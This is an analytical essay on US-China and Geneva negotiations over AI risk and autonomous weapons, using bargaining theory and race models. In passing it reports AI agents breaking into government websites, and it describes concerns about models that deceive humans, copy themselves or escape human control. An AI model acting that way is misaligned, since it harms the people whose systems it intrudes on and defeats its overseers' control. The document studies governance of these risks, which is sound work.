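# Pre-negotiation and stalemate in international talks on AI risk

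## The talks, the parties and the terms

Two sets of international talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ended in November 2026. In Shenzhen on 19 November, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Geneva, early on 21 November, the member states of a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to A News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

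Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the dangers of the most advanced civilian AI since 2023. They have issued many declarations, but no treaty on either subject binds the United States or China. One possible reason is that the governments that matter most find the situation without one quite acceptable.

### Military AI and frontier AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as A News explained after the Geneva conference. A military drone is not autonomous in this sense if a soldier at a screen chooses the target. The definition also includes some weapons that contain no AI. Military AI is a wider subject, because armies also use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and to sift intelligence, as the Czech site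 Volný described in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build most of them, mainly for civilian customers, but a model that can write software can also look for security flaws in a power company's software. Since September 2026 the US government has called the whole field "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Most researchers, however, use that term only for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability.

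A promise about autonomous weapons concerns armed forces that a government commands directly, but a promise about frontier AI mostly concerns companies, which the government then has to regulate. This is a large part of why it helps to treat the two subjects separately, even though the Shenzhen meeting touched on both.

The United States wants to keep its freedom to build military AI and has long preferred guidelines to law. At the 2021 review conference of the same Geneva treaty, its delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires, while Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. China's aims are less clear from the Shenzhen meeting. Xi said there that AI must always remain under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account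 mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Volný pointed out. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons at Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Supporters of such rules fear for civilians, and the UN human rights office also worries that these weapons will reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them.

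American and Chinese fears about frontier AI overlap a good deal. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and leading scientists in both countries. They found people on each side worried about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. A Chinese standards committee, for instance, told companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans or copy itself. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist, told a US Senate committee that loss of control could come within a few years. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people in both countries hold these fears, but not how many do. It is also two years old. A more recent list of shared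 concerns, in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and AI agents that operate without supervision. Agents are programs that carry out tasks online with little human involvement, and in 2026 some of OpenAI's broke into government websites in Australia and the United States.

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington also wants to keep its lead in AI, which Bessent described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump vowed in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" regulation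 of AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

Xi wants AI technology to be fairly shared as well as regulated. In 2023 the Chinese government offered support for discussions on an international institution under the UN to govern AI. China also wants American chips, or at least an end to the American rules that keep the best ones from Chinese buyers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those rules again to restrict remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Chinese regulators also fear that chatbots will produce text that undermines the Communist Party, a concern American officials do not share.

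### Where governments talk

Six forums matter here, and they overlap in membership more than in subject.

- **The US-China dialogue** is a channel between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, calls a dialogue on artificial intelligence.
- **The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)** is the 1980 treaty behind the Geneva talks, with 128 member states, separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and a rule that one objection blocks a decision.
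- **The UN General Assembly** includes every UN member and can decide by vote, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states; in October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a call, backed by 163 states, to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.
- **The REAIM summits** (the letters stand for Responsible AI in the Military Domain) began in The Hague in 2023 and produce non-binding texts on military AI that governments may endorse or ignore.
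- **The AI summits** began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and deal with civilian AI, at first mainly with the risks of frontier systems.
- **The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue**, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, are a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss how to govern it; both leave military AI out.

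### A lawsuit as a guide to the vocabulary

A lawsuit illustrates nearly all the terms that negotiation researchers use. Suppose a small engineering firm sues a large manufacturer over a faulty machine, and the two may settle before the trial.

Each firm's *non-agreement* is what it expects to have if they do not settle. Suppose both expect the court to award the small firm $5 million, and each expects to spend $1 million on lawyers. A trial would leave the small firm with $4 million, so it will accept no less. The manufacturer would be $6 million poorer, so it will pay no more. Any payment between $4 million and $6 million leaves both better off than a trial. This range is the *zone of agreement*, the set of deals that both sides prefer to non-agreement. The zone may be empty. If the small firm's lawyers convince it that the court will award $9 million, it will hold out for $8 million, which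 is more than the manufacturer will pay.

Talks are in *stalemate* when no current proposal is acceptable to everyone who has to consent. This can happen whether or not there is a zone of agreement. If the small firm demands $7 million and the manufacturer offers $3 million, they are in stalemate even though both would accept $5 million. An outside observer could not tell this from a stalemate with no zone of agreement, so twelve years without a treaty on autonomous weapons do not prove that no acceptable treaty exists.

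*Pre-negotiation* is the phase in which parties decide whether to negotiate, about what, with whom and in what form. If two firms are in dispute over a failed machine, their lawyers have to settle whether to meet, who will attend, and whether an old quarrel over unpaid invoices belongs in the same talks before anyone names a sum. Meanwhile, a retired engineer from each firm might meet over lunch to work out why the machine failed, with the knowledge of both boards, either of which can disown the meeting. The equivalent between countries is a *Track II dialogue*, in which unofficial experts talk, often with the knowledge of their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an example. Bengio and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both signed a statement from these meetings. Wasil and Durgin quote another statement, which called for "clear red lines" that would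 mean shutting an AI system down if it crossed them.

If the firms ask a former judge to carry offers between them, she is a *third party*. In diplomacy, a third party is a state, organisation or group of experts that helps the two principals agree without being one of them. The settlement she helps to draft might let the manufacturer stop its yearly payments if the small firm sells the design to a competitor. That clause is an *exit option*, which is a right agreed in advance to leave, suspend or relax a commitment under stated conditions.

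An *incident channel* is a direct line by which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. It is as if the two plant managers also exchanged telephone numbers, so that each could warn the other when a machine of the same type fails. Such a channel is easy to set up, but that doesn't settle which incidents warrant a warning. When Trump and Xi agreed on one in September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it.

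If 128 firms were suing instead, and a settlement needed every signature, they would be working under a *consensus rule*, which means a decision fails if any one participant objects. A single firm that thought it would probably win in court could delay the settlement for the other 127.

### Political and binding commitments

A *commitment* is an undertaking by a government about its future conduct. It can be political or legally binding. A political commitment is a statement of what a government intends to do, such as a joint communiqué or a summit declaration. A legally binding commitment is a treaty, or a protocol attached to one, and a state that breaks it breaks international law.

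A treaty is harder to enforce than a contract because a state can seldom take another state to court without its consent. A treaty differs from a political commitment mainly in being slower to make and to leave. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and other countries have their own procedures, so treaties take years to make. Leaving one usually requires formal notice and a waiting period. Two presidents can make a political commitment in an afternoon, and either of their successors can drop it without telling anyone. How much a government loses by dropping it depends on how much it values its reputation.

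This field already has both political commitments and binding law. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognises that frontier AI may cause serious harm but imposes no obligations. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is legally binding on the states that have joined it. The Shenzhen understanding is an especially thin political commitment. As TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

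A legally binding treaty can still be weak if it is so vague that no conduct would break it, and a political commitment can be precise and even include inspections. Under the Vienna Document, which was never a treaty, European and North American governments agreed to notify one another of large military exercises and to admit foreign inspectors. The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and some governments argue that these laws are enough.

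### When a stalemate is comfortable

If the court bans the two firms from selling the machine until it gives judgment, each loses money every week. If neither sees a way to win quickly, they are in what the political scientist I. William Zartman calls a *mutually hurting stalemate*, a deadlock that both sides find painful and believe they cannot escape by winning. A *ripe moment* comes when the parties perceive such a stalemate and can also see a negotiated way out.

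Suppose instead that the stalemate is comfortable. The case sits on the court's list for years while both firms go on selling, and the lawyers send a modest bill each quarter. Neither firm is pleased, but they have little reason to answer each other's letters, and each half expects its position to improve with time.

The talks on AI look more like the second case. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he expects the United States to do well without a deal. Bessent says that Chinese firms are ordering few of the American chips they can still buy because China is building up its own supply, and that China is "probably many years behind". He is not a neutral source, but if he is even partly right, the Chinese government is preparing to manage without American consent, and the American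 government thinks it has time. In Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the 100 or so countries that supported binding rules want them soon, but the military powers that oppose them lose little by waiting.

How comfortable the stalemate is depends on what governments believe, and that can change. One harm of the present arrangement is that AI agents break into government websites, and officials in Washington and Beijing may come to see it that way. But most of the harms on their shared list have not happened yet, and a government can easily discount a future harm when it thinks it has a lead today. What can talks achieve while the stalemate stays comfortable?

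## Why talks fail when both sides can do without a deal

The two firms in the lawsuit could settle because a trial would cost them a combined $2 million in lawyers' fees. If the trial were free, $5 million would be the only payment acceptable to both. If either firm were then slightly more optimistic about the trial, no payment would be acceptable to both.

Bargaining theorists write this as two conditions. Let u_A(x) and u_B(x) be what a deal x is worth to sides A and B, and let d_A and d_B be what each expects from non-agreement. The deal is possible only if u_A(x) ≥ d_A and u_B(x) ≥ d_B. If the sides can divide the value of a deal as they like, a zone of agreement exists only if its total value is at least d_A + d_B. That sum is large when both governments expect to do well without a deal.

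In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which deal two sides should reach when many deals would leave both better off than no deal. He listed a few properties of a reasonable settlement, such as that two sides in identical positions get the same. The only rule that satisfies them all is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, (u_A(x) − d_A) × (u_B(x) − d_B). When value can be divided freely, each side then gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of whatever the deal adds. A government can therefore get better terms by improving its position outside the talks, which is one thing China stands to gain from building up its own supply of chips.

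Nash's bargaining model left out time, so in 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two sides who take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. Suppose that a gain in the next round is worth 90% of the same gain now to A, but only 80% to B. If A makes the first offer, it gets (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%, of the gain from the deal. The more patient side gets more. But B accepts A's first offer, because both sides can work out how the bargaining would end. Impatience therefore explains who gets the better terms, but not why governments have talked in Geneva for twelve years without a treaty.

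### A race with illustrative numbers

Suppose A and B are racing to build a very powerful AI. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The winner gets a prize worth 100. A shared disaster would destroy the prize and cost each side 100. A thinks it would win the race with probability 0.7, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.5. If they race, the probability of disaster is r. Their non-agreement values are then:

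- for A, 70(1 − r) − 100r = 70 − 170r
- for B, 50(1 − r) − 100r = 50 − 150r
- for both together, 120 − 320r

Under a deal, the two sides divide the prize, cut the risk of disaster to 1% and pay 3 each to verify that the other is complying. The prize is then worth 99 on average. Subtracting 2 for their combined expected loss from disaster and 6 for verification leaves 91. A zone of agreement exists only if their combined value without a deal, 120 − 320r, is no more than 91, so r has to be above about 9%.

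At a disaster risk of 5%, A expects 61.5 from the race and B expects 42.5. They would need at least 104 between them to accept a deal, but a deal is worth only 91, and no change of wording or venue will close that gap. At a risk of 20%, A expects only 36 from the race and B only 20, so a deal adds 35 to their combined total. Nash's rule then gives A 53.5 and B 37.5, so A takes about 58% of the prize.

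The two estimates of winning add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is too high. This *mutual optimism* raises the two sides' combined demands by 20 percentage points of the prize, before any allowance for disaster. If B lowered its estimate to 0.3, the estimates would sum to 1 and the threshold would fall from 9% to 3%. At a disaster risk between those two levels, optimism alone prevents a deal.

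| What the two sides assume | Disaster risk needed for a deal |
|---|---|
| Estimates of winning sum to 1 | 3% |
| A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.5 | 9% |
| Both are certain they will win | 27% |
| 0.7 and 0.5, but disaster costs each side 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.7 and 0.5, but one side must take the whole prize | 36% |
| 0.7 and 0.5, but both must give up the prize | 44% |

The fourth row matters a lot in practice because someone who thinks of the disaster as human extinction will want a deal at a level of risk that someone who thinks of it as an expensive accident would accept without one.

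The sides may also disagree about the risk itself. If A puts it at 2% and B at 20%, a small zone of agreement exists, because B is worried enough to offer terms that A would accept. But Nash's rule then gives A nearly 69 and B only 22. A government that admits it fears AI can expect a worse deal, which is a reason to be careful with public statements by officials on either side.

### A prize that cannot be divided

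The 9% threshold depends on the assumption that A and B can share the prize in any proportion. They could share the commercial part through access to models, chip sales or cash payments. A decisive military lead is harder to share, because splitting it evenly would leave neither side ahead.

If the whole prize must go to A, B is left with −4, which is its share of the remaining risk plus its verification bill. B will accept that only if racing looks at least as bad, which requires a disaster risk of at least 36%. A moratorium is even harder to agree on, because A expects to win and so has more to give up. A will not agree until the risk reaches 44%. Real proposals are less extreme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training AI models above a fixed amount of computing but keep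 existing applications, so part of the prize survives. The paper acknowledges that its treaty would still give up the American lead and some useful capabilities. The treaty would also ban keeping more than about 16 top-end chips in one place outside monitored facilities, which suggests that the verification bill would not be negligible.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. Most involve several issues, and a state that loses on one can be compensated on another. Even a throne could in principle alternate between two claimants, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the worked example, a lottery giving A a 58% chance of the prize would be worth as much in advance as 58% of the prize. But if B lost the draw, it would hold −4, while at a disaster risk of 20% it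 could expect 20 by returning to the race. The lottery therefore solves the problem of division only if the loser can be trusted to accept the result.

### Optimism that talking does not cure

Fearon's main question was why states fight wars. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war costs each of them $20. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

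Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a persistent gap suggests that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. They could close the gap by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to mislead the other, because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japanese leaders repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

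A government with a secret lead in AI has a similar problem. To prove its lead, it would have to show the other side what its models can do, and perhaps how they do it. A government that is behind has good reason to hide that fact. Officials in Beijing learn little when Bessent says that China is far behind, because an American negotiator would want them to think so even if it were false. Mediators sometimes try to correct this kind of optimism, but they depend on what the two sides choose to tell them.

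With AI, secrecy may be a smaller part of the problem than disagreement over shared evidence. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Many of these experts read the same published results, so exchanging secrets would not remove their disagreement. Fearon would attribute such disagreement to the limits of human reasoning about a complicated subject, and he excludes it from his strictly rational account.

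Even two governments that agreed on the odds might not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate later.

A slower version of the problem arises when one side is growing stronger. The rising state may sincerely offer good terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding more once it has the power to get it. The declining state may then attack early, more because it fears the terms it would later have to accept than because it fears a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state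 develops it. This reasoning holds only if governments come to believe that a decisive lead is close, but if they do, the leader's rivals will have little reason to trust its promise to be generous afterwards.

### A long future delays agreement

Political scientists of the 1980s were more hopeful about promises between states. They often described arms control as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. A long future seemed to favour cooperation, because the threat of retaliation can deter both sides from breaking the deal if they expect to interact for many years.

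Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that two states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and that they will usually disagree about which deal to make. His model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, two deals are possible and each state prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off for as long as they have no deal. Once one gives in, the second phase begins, and the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms of the deal the other preferred.

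A long future makes retaliation more costly to a cheat, so the states can enforce more deals. But it also means that the winner of the bargaining phase will enjoy the better terms for longer, which makes it worth holding out. The formula for the average wait, when neither gives in at once, is

(x − y) / (i × [1 + c_A + c_B − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, i is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c_A and c_B are their yearly costs of non-agreement. In Fearon's own example, the difference is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average wait is then one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the wait doubles. If the discount rate stays at 10% but each state's cost falls from 5 to 0.5, the wait is ten years. In this model a comfortable stalemate can last a long time even though a zone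 of agreement exists throughout.

The outcomes above are the slowest the model produces, and in others one state may give in at the start. The model also allows only two deals, while real negotiators can agree on something in between. When theorists allow that, some versions of the model produce long delays and others produce none.

Fearon supports the argument with the early Cold War. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". He thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Bessent's remarks about the American lead in AI sound much the same. Serious talks became easier to start when satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors on the ground.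 After that, the two governments argued mostly about which missiles to count. The case is suggestive, but the lack of inspections in the 1950s would also explain part of the delay. Fearon calls his evidence preliminary, because it is hard to measure how much a government cares about the future.

He also considers states that expect any deal to be unenforceable. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks like a vague agreement of this sort, though it could also have come from two presidents who simply wanted a successful summit.

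Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be available only for a limited time, which may be the case with AI. A government that expects a decisive breakthrough in three years has less time to hold out for better terms, so it could sign a deal sooner. But it also has less reason to keep the deal if the winner of the race will be too strong to punish.

### Models of AI races

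Formal models of an AI race differ mainly in what the racers can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a single race between several teams. The first to finish gains an enormous advantage, and any team can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. So can information, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. Openness between the two sides in a negotiation could therefore correct mutual optimism and reveal a zone of agreement, but if the talks failed anyway, it could leave both sides in a more dangerous race. However, the teams in this model cannot strike bargains or punish each other over time.

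*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a useful advance or an accident that harms both. Any advance could be the decisive breakthrough, but neither state knows beforehand which one will be. The leader can offer to share its older technology if the laggard stops its own research. If either state breaks this deal, they race from then on.

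When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. When they are worth more, the laggard will always race unless the leader shares, and whether a deal works depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two advances behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't think sharing is worthwhile. When they reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every distance, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything. A deal can therefore be easier to reach when losing the race would be worse.

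The deal to share technology also works in some cases where cash payments would not. If the laggard takes cash instead, it falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

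Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard will leave the breakthrough to the leader, and it's hard to imagine Xi agreeing to that in public. They also count a decision not to restrict technology exports as a form of sharing, but American policy has been moving the other way, and Washington tightened its chip rules again in November. If Bessent is right about the size of the American lead, one reason, under their model, may be that Washington sees too little danger of being overtaken to share technology in return for Chinese restraint.

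### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who oppose a treaty on advanced AI, and some who would like one, think the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, and that any agreement would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. In 2026 Hunter Ash, who places himself about as far from the AI safety camp as possible, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attack by holding nuclear weapons without firing them. But on the assumptions of people who fear superintelligence, building it amounts to using it. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds in secret and keeps control of the result. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

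*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies with a small model. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from disaster and p the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival pauses, a side gets 0 by pausing too and an expected (1 − p)W − pD by building. Building is then worse than pausing if p is greater than W / (W + D). This threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure, if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. Above the threshold the race is a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to pause if the other will pause and to build if the other will build. An agreement then needs reliable assurance that the other side has stopped, but it doesn't need punishments. The threshold doesn't depend on how much a side would lose if its rival won.

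Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then a race risks war between great powers and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a "trust dilemma" and think cooperation is possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

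These arguments show that a prisoner's dilemma isn't inevitable, but not that governments are above the threshold. The essay mostly cites the heads of AI companies as evidence that decision-makers take the danger seriously, and two of them have put the probability at 10% or more. But company heads don't sign treaties, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he thinks the danger is less likely or values winning more. Even in a stag hunt, one sceptical government is enough to prevent cooperation, because the other can't be sure that it will stop.

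In his 1995 article, Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states in a pure stag hunt would fail to coordinate by talking. The American and Chinese governments have talked, and companies in both countries are still developing AI. Either the two governments doubt that they could verify a pause, or at least one of them does not want a pause on any terms it has seen.

His 1998 article suggests why both camps are unsatisfactory. A choice between "pause" and "build" leaves out the terms of a deal, such as where the limit lies, who inspects and what the leader gets for giving up its lead. Both descriptions can apply in the worked example, where the sides can divide the prize. Suppose they divide it by Nash's rule, and a side that cheats without being caught is sure to win but brings back the full risk of the race. If the risk of disaster is below 9%, no deal exists. From 9% to about 22%, a deal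 exists, but each side would gain by cheating on it. Above about 29%, neither would gain by cheating, and assurance that the other side is complying would be enough.

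## What has to be settled before formal talks begin: the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Before two governments can argue about where to set a limit on AI or who inspects, they have to get through pre-negotiation. Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who had worked on the Arab-Israeli talks of the 1970s, complained in 1985 that theories of negotiation left out this stage and began with the parties already negotiating. In his experience, persuading them to negotiate was often harder than reaching a deal afterwards.

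Saunders divided the work that precedes formal talks into phases. The parties first define the problem in terms similar enough that they are discussing the same thing. Each then commits to seeking a negotiated settlement, which it will do only if it thinks the present situation is worse than a deal it could plausibly get. They then arrange the talks. The United States and China have not followed this order on AI. They have arranged several meetings without agreeing on what counts as a serious AI risk, and their comfortable stalemate gives them little reason to commit to seeking a settlement.

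In 1989 Zartman listed what governments gain from pre-negotiation. They lower the risk of negotiating by finding out privately whether the other side would welcome an offer before they make it in public. They estimate what they would give up in a deal and what they would lose if talks failed. They test reciprocity by making a small concession and watching for one in return. Leaders also get time to build support at home, where most deals have opponents. The parties choose the participants and the agenda, often leaving out an issue that would make the talks fail.

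Zartman's list appeared in *Getting to the Table*, a collection edited by the political scientist Janice Gross Stein. Its cases cover US-Soviet arms control, Arab-Israeli diplomacy, free trade between Canada and the United States, and the Uruguay Round of world trade talks. The Uruguay Round shows how much can depend on the agenda. The United States wanted to include trade in services, and Brazil and India led the developing countries that objected. Governments argued about it for roughly four years before they put services on a formally separate track in 1986 and began the talks.

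Stein also concluded that parties may enter pre-negotiation for reasons other than reaching a deal. The Reagan administration opened talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 partly because West European governments, which were about to host new American missiles, needed to show their voters that someone was negotiating. Attending talks is therefore weak evidence of what a government wants. But talks that begin for other reasons can still end in a deal, as these did when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the missiles in 1987.

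### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. This was about the least they could have committed to, because neither president had to give anything up or say which risks he had in mind, and they left the agenda to their officials.

Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The United States had imposed those controls on advanced chips in October 2022.

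The list of agencies suggests a slightly less lopsided meeting, because China sent technical agencies, though diplomats led the delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which also included the science ministry and the regulators for industry and the internet. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse.

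The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on a project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about the chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making rules, which the United States would not endorse.

The two governments failed to settle participants and an agenda at Geneva, which they could have done by telephone beforehand. The meeting was more useful for estimating what an agreement would require them to give up. Each side learned what the other wanted to discuss, and the Americans learned that China might want concessions on chips in return for cooperating.

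In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. The timing fits, but it's hard to know how much the meeting contributed, because the United States had already declared the same policy for its own weapons in 2022 and the presidents' advisers had other ways to talk.

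### Unofficial talks during the freeze

A second round was scheduled, but according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), it never reached the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025. American and Chinese officials still negotiated about AI during this period, but mostly about chips.

Experts continued to meet unofficially. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, began in England in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants set out some of the red lines they wanted, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a separate Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

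Meetings like these are useful for work that officials find risky. A retired diplomat can ask whether Beijing would accept a particular definition of "loss of control", and if the answer is no, neither government has been publicly refused. Scientists can also agree on vocabulary without anyone at home accusing them of making a concession.

It is hard to show that Track II dialogues changed what governments did. Influential Chinese figures did call for official talks. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did so at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich a month later. In May the two governments agreed to resume official talks. But Trump was visiting Beijing anyway, and Anthropic had just built a model, Claude Mythos, that could find security flaws experts had missed for decades. Either could explain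 the timing, even if Track II had no influence.

Similar wording is weak evidence too. The scientists' red lines in Beijing resemble the Chinese standards committee's warning about models that deceive humans or copy themselves, but the committee published its warning a few weeks before the scientists met. The scientists may have followed the committee, or both may have read the same research.

Participants' accounts may overstate a dialogue's influence, because people who gave their time to it would like to think that it mattered. In October 2026, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, after conversations with leading Track II participants and others, that cooperation looked more likely than it had some months before. A government memo tracing a negotiating position to one of these meetings would be better evidence, but governments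 tend to keep such papers secret for decades.

Laboratory work may have done as much as dialogue to bring the two sides' views of the problem closer together. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer took this as a sign that both sides are now concerned about such risks, so he expected more from talks in 2026 than in 2024.

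### The trade negotiators take over

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, and Trump was lukewarm in public. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor.

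Bessent was keener, and counted the planned talks on AI among the three most important achievements of the visit. He defined their purpose narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other "non-state actors". An advantage of this definition is that neither government has to admit that it fears the other or accept limits on its own conduct. But it leaves out a great deal, including the risk that a company in either country loses control of its own model. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want a wider discussion and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

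By November, Bessent had broadened his description of the dialogue to include preventing misunderstandings between the two systems as well as exchanging testing methods, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The broader purpose may be better, but after six months the two governments were evidently still working out what the talks were for.

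Bessent had said in May that talks might begin within four to eight weeks. They began about four months later, on 20 September, when he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes consultations on the economy and trade, and mentions only in its final sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel.

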